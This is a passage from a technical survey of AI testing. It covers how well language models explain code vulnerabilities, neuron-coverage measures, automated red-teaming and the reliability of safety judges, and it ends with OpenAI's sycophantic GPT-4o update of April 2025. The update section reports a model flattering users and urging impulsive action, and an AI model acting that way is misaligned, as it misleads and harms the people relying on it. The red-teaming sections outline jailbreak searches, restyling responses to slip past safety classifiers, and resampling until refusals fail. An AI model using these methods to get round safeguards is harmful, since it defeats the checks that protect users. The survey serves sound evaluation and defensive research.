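The last line uses memory that the program has just released. A model correctly answered that the code contains a use-after-free bug, but identified the wrong line. The comment on the first line is out of date, because `cache_remove` only deletes the key from an index. Relying on that comment, the model concluded that the first line had released the entry and that the bug was the second line's use of it. A programmer who followed this explanation might change the second line and leave the real bug unfixed. A second model,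 asked to check the explanation, also relied on the comment.

Hu and colleagues tested four models on 64 pairs of real functions, each pair containing a version with a use-after-free bug and the repaired version. The models classified 46% to 60% of the functions correctly, while guessing would get about 50%. They correctly named the type of bug in only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Between 19% and 34% of their answers relied on claims about code outside the excerpt, which nobody could verify from the excerpt alone.

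In a larger experiment, six models filled in a structured record of when each function allocated, used and released memory, and an automated checker compared the record with the code. The records contained flaws about as often when the model's verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. In each group, 39% of the records got the order or effect of an operation wrong. Agreement between models wasn't reliable evidence either. Of the 1,468 functions that all six examined, 103 were safe, but all six called them vulnerable.

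These models were given only excerpts and couldn't run anything, so agents that can test their ideas should do better. The checker also counts omissions from the record, such as a missing variable, which don't necessarily mean the model misunderstood the code. And the bugs were memory and resource errors, which have precise definitions. A logic bug leaves more room for a wrong explanation, because the model also has to supply the rule that the code breaks.

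### Three models and one shared finding

Models searching whole projects for vulnerabilities agree much less often. The security company Echo had Z.ai's GLM-5.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 search the same three open-source projects with the same instructions and tools. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models produced 446 findings. Removing duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker couldn't reach left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

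Echo concludes that different models notice different weaknesses. But chance alone could produce almost the same numbers. Suppose the projects contain 288 issues and each model has a 1 in 6 chance of finding any one of them, independently of the others. The expected counts are:

found by exactly one model = 3 × 288 × (1/6) × (5/6)² = 100

found by exactly two = 3 × 288 × (1/6)² × (5/6) = 20

found by all three = 288 × (1/6)³ ≈ 1.3

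If this is roughly right, running the same model again might reveal nearly as many new issues as switching to another model. Comparing repeated runs of one model would test that. About 167 issues would also remain that no model found. The true number could be higher, because the calculation assumes that all issues are equally easy to find. When some are easier than others, models tend to find the same ones, which makes the estimate too low.

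The models' severity ratings also differed. They rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after testing. One issue was in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated the issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour, not a vulnerability. Echo rated it low after testing it.

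## Coverage measures for neural networks, 2017 to 2026

Programmers write the rules in ordinary software, but a neural network learns its rules from examples. It consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value to other neurons. Training sets the weights, and the code that runs the network only does this arithmetic.

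Line coverage is almost useless for neural networks, because every picture sent to an image classifier goes through the same multiplications in the same order, whether the answer is right or wrong. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested 15 networks for tasks such as reading handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten random inputs were enough for 100% line coverage of every network. Line coverage also misses wrong weights, because the weights are in a file of numbers that the code reads.

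Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input / all neurons

With outputs scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs gave neuron coverage of between 0.3% and 33.1%.

### A network with three neurons

Suppose a self-driving car has a network with three neurons (an invented example). One outputs 1 if the camera shows a vehicle ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Another does the same for stop signs. The third decides whether to brake:

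brake = max(0, 1 × vehicle + 0.2 × sign − 0.3)

The car brakes if the result is above 0. The 0.2 is a mistake because it is too low for a stop sign alone to make the car brake. The table uses a coverage threshold of 0.

| Picture | Vehicle | Sign | Brake | Neuron coverage | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and stop sign | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 100% | Brakes, correctly |
| Vehicle only | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 67% | Brakes, correctly |
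| Stop sign only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | Drives on, wrongly |

A single picture of a vehicle next to a stop sign gives 100% coverage and a correct answer, so the wrong weight remains an untriggered fault. If the tester adds the picture with only a stop sign, the car drives past the sign, but coverage stays at 100%. The failure goes unrecognised unless someone has recorded that the car should stop there.

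The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.95, the first picture would cover only two of the three neurons.

### What found the errors in DeepXplore

DeepXplore is also the name of the tool that Pei and colleagues built. It searches for inputs on which several networks disagree:

1. Start with an input that all the networks classify the same way.
2. Pick one network at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
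3. Calculate how small changes to the input would affect this score:

   score = other networks' confidence in the original answer − λ₁ × chosen network's confidence in it + λ₂ × the neuron's output

4. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises the score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the networks disagree.

Step 3 works because a network's outputs usually change gradually with its inputs, so calculus can show how to change the input. A fuzzer has no such guide to the padding that crashes the web-server function. The tool allows only changes that could plausibly occur, such as darker lighting or dirt on the lens. In one case, darkening a road scene made a steering network turn right, into a guard rail, instead of left.

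The oracle flags an input when the networks disagree, as in differential testing, so it misses any mistake they all share. Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes were unlikely because developers usually train networks independently. But the networks that Pei's team compared on each task had learned from the same dataset, and even Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had often failed on the same inputs.

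Pei and colleagues tested what coverage contributed by running the search on handwritten digits with λ₂ set to 0, which removes the neuron from the score, and then with λ₂ set to 1. Each run started from 2,000 images.

| Run | Disagreements without coverage | Disagreements with coverage | Average change to the image without coverage | Average change with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 237.9 | 283.3 |
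| 2 | 789 | 680 | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The search found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements when it also pursued coverage, so coverage didn't account for the errors it found. Pei and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because many disagreements can have the same cause, and they wanted more diverse ones. However, they measured diversity by how far each new image was from its original. The table therefore shows that the images changed more, but not that the failures had more causes.

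There is better evidence that neuron coverage responds to different kinds of input. In one digit-reading network, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had about 74 active neurons in common, while images of different digits had 46.

But complete coverage is easy to reach. For the digit networks, DeepXplore needed nine starting images and about seven seconds when coverage excluded some layers whose neurons are hard to activate.

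### Finer criteria

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) introduced more demanding measures. One divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range. A third counts the neurons that are among the most active in their layer for at least one test input.

The first of these would require more than one picture for the three-neuron network, but those pictures could still miss the mistake. If the vehicle and the sign are equally visible in each picture, and the pictures range from showing neither to showing both completely, they can cover every section of every neuron without ever showing a sign without a vehicle.

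A measure modelled on MC/DC would do better here. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) describes a tool called DeepCover, whose criteria concern how neurons in one layer affect those in the next. One criterion requires two inputs for which only one neuron in a layer differs and a neuron in the next layer switches on or off. A tester trying to satisfy it might add a stop sign to an image of an empty road and find that the brake neuron stays at 0. But the criterion requires comparing tests in pairs, and 10,000 tests form about 50 million pairs.

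Ma and colleagues supported their measures by showing that coverage tended to rise when they added adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. But in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples throughout the space that such criteria divide up. They argued that tests with high coverage had probably found faults because the search was designed to find wrong answers, not because of the coverage.

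### What happens when a search maximises coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this directly. They took two standard methods for creating adversarial examples, which look for a small change to an image that makes the network's output wrong, and added the goal of spreading activity evenly across the neurons in a layer. This activates neurons that would otherwise stay inactive, which usually raises coverage. The experiment produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks.

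They looked for a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more) between coverage and three qualities of a good test suite, with 64 comparisons for each.

| Quality | Strong positive correlations | Correlations in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection: how often the network was wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness: how realistic the images looked | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output variety: how evenly the answers were spread | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

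The share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% without the extra goal to 53% with a small weight on it and 35% with the largest weight. Some of this fall is expected, because a search with two goals usually does worse on each. Most correlations between coverage and defect detection were weak, and their averages were mostly close to zero. The results are therefore stronger evidence that coverage is a poor guide to failures than that it prevents testers from finding them.

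Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 images of each digit, all of which the network read correctly, and altered them to increase coverage by about 40%. The network then read 45% of the altered images as an 8. Variety fell because images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the images look more like an 8.

They also examined images generated by DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest. Many road scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels. Nobody could steer from a blank image, so a model's wrong steering prediction on one doesn't reveal a useful bug.

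*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) looked at whether coverage helps improve networks. According to a summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining on tests from a coverage-guided search raised coverage without a matching rise in quality. The search was also less effective than a standard adversarial attack.

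### The case for better measures

Harel-Canada and colleagues argue that maximising neuron coverage is a bad goal for generating tests, though they don't claim that the measure is useless. Other researchers responded by changing what to count. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) argue in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* for identifying the neurons that matter most to a network's decisions and using them to judge how diverse a test set is.

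Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. Its developers objected that thresholds discard information and that earlier measures treat neurons as if they were independent. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the new measure creates a new problem, because adding tests can lower coverage. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

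The developers responded by ignoring any test that lowers the total, but the final value then depends on the order of the tests. Running the 5 and −5 tests first gives 62.5, while running the 10 and −10 tests first gives 100. In experiments with real images, shuffling the tests changed the result by up to 10.4%.

Kim and colleagues still think coverage can be useful, but they object to judging it mainly by adversarial examples. A test set of only unusual cases might expose many failures while leaving most normal behaviour untested, so it should have low coverage. Because developers also make other mistakes, such as errors in the training code, they recommend mutation testing with mistakes like these to see whether tests with higher coverage detect more of them.

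### Coverage in language models

Most of this work used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on language models, including BERT, T5, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. For classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added 5,000 altered copies. The alterations changed the model's answer in one version of the experiment and were harmless in the other.

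For example, in one task the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect its answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. A measure that is sensitive to errors should rise more for the kind of change that reverses the answer.

Across all the criteria Ren and colleagues tested, texts that caused errors added only about 0.3 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones. In GPT-2 and Llama, the error-causing texts raised the measure that counts outputs outside the training range by 22.1 points, but harmless texts raised it by 21.6. At a low threshold, basic neuron coverage in BERT was already 100% before any texts were added, so it couldn't rise further.

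This comparison may be slightly unfair to coverage, because an altered input can be a useful test even if the model answers correctly. Kim and colleagues planted faults in an image network and found that images with harmless adversarial changes detected 46 of 101 faults, while the original images detected 44.

The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and setting, coverage rose as the texts became more spread out, and in 30 it rose as the mix of categories became more balanced. Using coverage to guide the search for misleading texts helped only a little, producing 4.56% more of them. (The paper's introduction gives 3.35%.)

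Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the words in a text, which makes the calculation manageable but could hide a brief response. A neuron that outputs 1 for one word in a 100-word text and 0 for the rest averages only 0.01.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, got more encouraging results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They gave a Llama 2 chat model 200 prompts of each of four kinds: ordinary questions, paraphrases of those questions, harmful requests it should refuse, and similar requests with text added to prevent the refusal. They then grouped the prompts by the model's internal activity.

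Early in the network, the plain harmful requests and the jailbreaks fell into one group, but they had separated by the last block of layers. The ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed together throughout. Zhou and colleagues built on such differences to make a detector that distinguished jailbreaks from normal prompts with an average accuracy of 93.61%, as early as the first word or word fragment of the reply. They also used coverage to choose which prompts to test first and to guide a search for new jailbreaks.

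A model's internal activity can contain a lot of information about how it will behave. But a high score at recognising a known type of attack doesn't show that a coverage percentage is a good measure of how much behaviour remains untested.

Storage and computation are also obstacles. Storing the internal activity for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes, and Zhou and colleagues rejected several of the finer criteria because using them would require running the model on all its training data.

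### What a useful measure would count

Kim and colleagues set three basic requirements for a coverage measure. It should never fall when someone adds a test, it should not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much is left to cover. Neuron coverage meets all three, so these requirements aren't enough.

The harder problem is choosing what to count. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that one neuron may respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars, so activating it doesn't test any particular behaviour. Even when each neuron has a clear meaning, a failure can depend on a combination of them. The three-neuron network fails only when there is a sign and no vehicle. A measure that counted combinations of those two features would score the picture with both at 25% rather than 100%, and full coverage would require the picture that exposes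 the mistake.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impossible, as does testing every path through a program. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations. But they form only 190 pairs, each with four possible combinations, so a tester could aim to cover those 760 instead. Kim and colleagues describe a similar 2023 method by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, which uses a separate network to extract features from the inputs, then counts the combinations that the tests include. Its results correlate strongly with fault detection.

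The method uses only inputs, so it could also work for models whose internal activity is secret or too expensive to store. For a language model, the features might include a request's subject and phrasing, which are close to the risk categories and prompt styles that red-teamers already count.

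## Automated red-teaming and its judges, 2022 to 2026

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI model misbehave, so that its developers find the failures before its users do. In automated red-teaming, software, usually another model, searches for prompts that lead to bad responses. A judge then labels each response as acceptable or not. People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so the judge is usually a classifier or a language model.

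As in software testing, red-teaming can miss a fault because the search never produces a prompt that triggers it, or because the judge marks the resulting failure as acceptable.

### Half a million questions for a chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the basic method:

1. One language model writes test questions.
2. The target model answers them.
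3. A classifier picks out the answers that look harmful.

The target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. Gopher also generated the questions, and a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters classified the answers as offensive or not. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) led to an answer classified as offensive.

Perez and colleagues then trained the question writer further, rewarding it whenever the classifier rated an answer as offensive. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of questions led to flagged answers. But 78% of the questions contained the same word, because the training had concentrated them on one weakness.

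Of 2,598 questions that paid people had written to provoke a chatbot, about 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's first batch. The people and the model therefore produced different kinds of prompt.

Perez and colleagues acknowledged two limits of the method. Finding no harmful answers would have been evidence only about the kinds of question they tested. A flawed classifier could also miss whole types of failure. Lowering its threshold would catch more failures but produce more false alarms.

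### A grid of risks and styles

Later systems try to stop the search from settling on one weakness. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google DeepMind rewards its red-teaming model for using fundamentally different techniques instead of new wordings, and OpenAI requires its model not to converge on a single style.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, build variety into the search with a grid. It has ten rows for categories of risk, such as self-harm or criminal planning, and ten columns for styles of prompt. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

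1. Pick a prompt from the grid at random, and a different cell to aim for. Favour cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new prompt to the target model.
4. Have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. Keep whichever prompt led to the more unsafe response.

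Like a coverage-guided fuzzer, the system builds on earlier finds, so a prompt that works in one cell can become the starting point for another. A version of the system that started from scratch each time did worse.

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against two Llama models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with people's on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time and people agreed with each other 83% of the time, so by this measure GPT-4 was about as reliable as a second person.

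### What a full grid leaves out

A cell counts as filled once it contains a single prompt, just as a line of code counts as covered once it has run. Thousands of other prompts might belong in the same cell, and some could cause much worse responses. A risk outside the ten categories has no cell, just as a missing check has no line of code to cover. Samvelyan and colleagues also put each prompt in the cell that the rewriting model was aiming for, without separately checking that it belonged there, so a full grid shows only which cells the search targeted.

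Shihab and Afrin (2026) measured how much a nearly full grid can miss in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They studied models that score reasoning steps, but the arithmetic applies to any grid. In one experiment, they gave each of 576 cells a known severity, with 1 as the worst. Whenever the search reached a cell, they "repaired" it by reducing its severity to about 0.017.

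| Cells reached and repaired | Worst severity left anywhere |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Coverage does limit the average severity. If ρ is the share of cells repaired, ε the worst severity among them and U the worst among the rest, then

average severity ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)U

With 96% of cells repaired, the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04. The worst cell's severity, 0.62, is about 15 times that average. Shihab and Afrin proved that the share of cells covered is not enough to guarantee anything about the worst cell.

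Red-teamers still report this kind of coverage. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, tracks how many combinations of risk category and strategy its successful attacks cover. *AutoPI* points out that each study measures diversity over its own set of strategies, so 90% in one study may represent less diversity than 60% in another.

Even within one study, methods with equal coverage can differ widely in how many failures they find. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) groups similar failures and measures coverage as the share of groups each method finds. A diversity-seeking search and random sampling both averaged 78%, but the search found substantially more failures.

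### Attacks that succeed without harmful answers

All these success rates depend on a judge. In many early studies, the judge counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help with that". Like a crash oracle, this test requires no understanding of the request. But it overcounts failures by treating nonsense as a successful attack, whereas a crash oracle undercounts them by accepting wrong answers.

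Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Souly and colleagues proposed a judge that also asks whether a response would be useful to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 if it didn't, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. So a vague and unconvincing answer scores close to zero even if the model didn't refuse.

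To test this judge, five people rated 1,361 responses on the same scale. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for the new judge. The phrase search also did poorly at identifying which attacks worked best. Its ranking of attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

Many of the "successes" were empty because attacks that overcome refusals also tend to make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this by applying 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. The attacks best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

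An attack's measured success rate still depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried one attack on 150 combinations of request and model. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96%), while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 4 (2.7%). They read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

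A judge that seems stricter isn't always stricter. In the same study, a trained classifier found no successes for another attack, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found 56 out of 150.

### Measuring a judge's errors

When judges disagree, researchers need human labels to tell which one is wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on 1,040 responses to one kind of attack. One of the researchers labelled every response under written rules and found 48 real successes, or 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, with rates calculated from the counts.

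| Judge | Real successes missed, out of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, out of 992 | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the true rate even though it caught only 13 of the 48 successes, because its false positives nearly equalled the successes it missed. A judge can therefore produce a plausible rate when most of the responses it flags are false positives.

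Many of these errors have simple causes. Of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses, 23 were misinformation, for which it has no category. It also receives only the response, not the request, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Other disagreements are about what counts as harm. When a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, some judges count the answer as a successful attack and others treat it as parody. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had their own definition of harm, and 23 had none.

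A judge's error rates also vary with the responses it grades. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses in different styles without changing their content. Human labels barely changed, but when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. In another test, they altered harmful responses to fool the judges, and WildGuard missed all of them, up from 2%.

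A judge's accuracy also depends on the attack and the target model. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers reviewed 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with only 1,437 (22%) of the flags. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better on average than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's responses to undisguised requests and 58% of another's.

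These were unusually hard cases, because one judge had already flagged every response as a failure. The study also can't show how many failures judges miss, since nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had accepted.

An attack can exploit a judge's errors by accident. Some attacks generate thousands of responses to each request and count as successful if the judge flags any of them as harmful. If all the responses are harmless and the judge wrongly flags 2% of them, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 responses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. In one comparison, an attack of this type had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

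*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the latest large measurement of missed failures. It tested seven safety judges on about 35,000 responses to disguised requests in Chinese. The best judge missed 36% of the unsafe responses and the worst, WildGuard, missed 77%. For two of the 21 kinds of disguise, every judge missed at least 73% of the unsafe responses, and those two kinds also caused unsafe responses most often.

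Stronger AI models produced most of the reference labels in this study, and experts checked samples. Some of the labels are debatable. In one case, a model translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. The reference label was "unsafe" because the translation came without a warning. One judge called the translation safe, and many readers would probably agree.

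Strong general-purpose models can do much better than specialised judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person labelled the same 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Their agreement on whether a response was unsafe had a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence.

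### When a 1% failure rate looks like 2.7%

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Specificity, c, is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will report

observed rate = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term is the failures it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 1% are failures. The judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%:

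| | Judge flags it | Judge accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Acceptable response | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 268 | 9,732 | 10,000 |

The judge's flags give a failure rate of 2.7%, nearly three times the true rate. Only 70 of the 268 flags, about a quarter, are correct, and the judge misses 30% of the failures.

False alarms also hide progress, because the judge would report a failure rate of 2% even for a model with no failures. If the developers fix half of the failures, the judge will flag 35 real failures and 199 acceptable responses. The observed rate falls from 2.7% to 2.3%, so halving the failures looks like a reduction of about an eighth.

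### Correcting the judge with human labels

If testers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0268 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0068 / 0.68 = 1%. People estimate s and c by labeling a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's.

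The correction works well when failures are common but is unreliable when they are rare. With 200 labelled acceptable responses, an estimate of specificity is typically off by about one percentage point. If the true specificity is 98%, an estimate of 99% gives a corrected failure rate of 2.4%, while an estimate of 97% gives −0.5%.

Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct estimates of how often AI recommenders suggested items outside a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

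Sensitivity is even harder to measure. A random sample of 200 responses would contain about two failures, too few to tell whether the judge catches 50% or 90% of failures. Finding 100 failures would require labeling about 10,000 responses, and those labels would be enough to estimate the failure rate without a judge.

Reviewing only the flagged responses takes much less work. In the example, labeling all 268 would remove every false alarm. But the 30 missed failures are scattered among the 9,732 accepted responses, and a random sample of 300 of those would contain fewer than one missed failure on average.

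*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that s + c − 1 is small. For WildGuard on the Chinese requests, that number is about 0.2, so the formula multiplies any error in the observed rate by about five. For another judge, PolyGuard, it is negative, because PolyGuard flagged 69% of safe responses and only 43% of unsafe ones.

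The same paper considers a method that avoids estimating s and c. It starts with the failure rate that people found in the labelled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's rate on all the responses differs from its rate on that sample. For rare failures, however, that starting rate is still based on very few cases.

Both methods also depend on where the labels come from. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that labelling more responses makes a corrected estimate more precise but doesn't test the assumption that the judge makes the same errors on new data. Style, target model and type of attack change those errors. Testers comparing two attacks may therefore need a separate labelled sample for each.

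### The case that search is the tighter limit

Even a perfect judge can assess only the responses that a search produces. The study of Chinese requests allows a rough comparison of the two limits. Replacing the seven judges with a perfect one would catch between 1.6 and 4.3 times as many of the unsafe responses. Disguising the requests had a larger effect: the four target models gave unsafe responses to between 0.9% and 3.4% of the plain requests, and to between 12% and 30% of the disguised ones. Depending on the model, that is 7 to 16 times as many. (The two sets of requests weren't perfectly matched, so these ratios are approximate.)

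Wan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they switched from a weak attack to a much stronger one, the success rate rose by 58 to 91 percentage points, whichever judge they used. For the weak attack, switching judges changed the rate by only a few points.

Testing with a single attack can also make a model look safer than it is. None of the 37 attacks that Souly and colleagues tested had an average score above 0.74 across three models. Choosing the best attack for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. Part of this rise may come from judge error, because taking the highest of many scores also selects responses that the judge wrongly scored as harmful.

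Sometimes the search only has to ask again. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any disguise. In the main test, their StrongREJECT-style judge had found no unsafe answers to the plain requests. After 100 attempts, it found at least one for half of them. If each attempt has a probability q of causing a failure, and attempts are independent, then

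P(at least one failure in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

With q at 1%, the chance is about 60% after 90 attempts. More attempts also make at least one false alarm more likely, and some of the responses were incoherent, so the figure of half may be too high.

Random testing may produce no examples of a very rare failure to judge. If a model fails 3 times in 100,000 responses, there is a 74% chance that 10,000 random responses contain no failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a way around this called importance sampling, in which testers choose more inputs of the kinds that tend to cause failures, then give each failure less weight. If they make a kind of input 100 times as common as it is in normal use, each failure it causes counts as one hundredth of a failure.

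Estimating failure rates from a search reduces the number of tests needed, but it can't account for failures the search doesn't reach. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared such estimates with direct counts. The estimates could be far too low where the sampling had found the smallest share of the known failures, and far too high when a single rare failure dominated the result.

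Testers can at least estimate how much remains unseen. A method from 1953, the Good–Turing estimator, uses the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next test shows a new type of failure ≈ types seen once / number of tests

If 10,000 tests reveal 20 types of failure and 8 of them appeared only once, the chance that the next session has a new type of failure is about 0.08%. With a million sessions a day, about 800 would have a type of failure that testing never found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid whenever developers stop testing, even if they keep checking the number and stop as soon as it looks good enough.

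Their method requires tests that resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way. It bounds how often new failures will occur, but not how bad they could be. It also needs correct labels for failures, although a judge can do part of the labelling.

In automated red-teaming, the judge often steers the search. Perez and colleagues used the classifier's score to reward their question writer, and Rainbow Teaming uses a judge to choose which prompt to keep in each cell. If a judge can't detect some type of failure, prompts that cause it earn no reward, and the search moves away from them. Some apparent limits of the search may therefore come from the judge.

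## Failures that AI evaluations ran but did not recognise, 2025 and 2026

In an experiment, researchers can count a judge's errors because people have labelled the responses. Outside experiments, people usually discover a missed failure only if it causes trouble later or someone reviews the records. AI companies have described several such cases in enough detail to work out which part of the testing failed.

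A failure was unrecognised if a perfect judge would have caught the problem from what the model did during testing. Otherwise, the fault was untriggered.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

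In part of the training, the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and highly rated answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

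Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test prompts for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus sensitive subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
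| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

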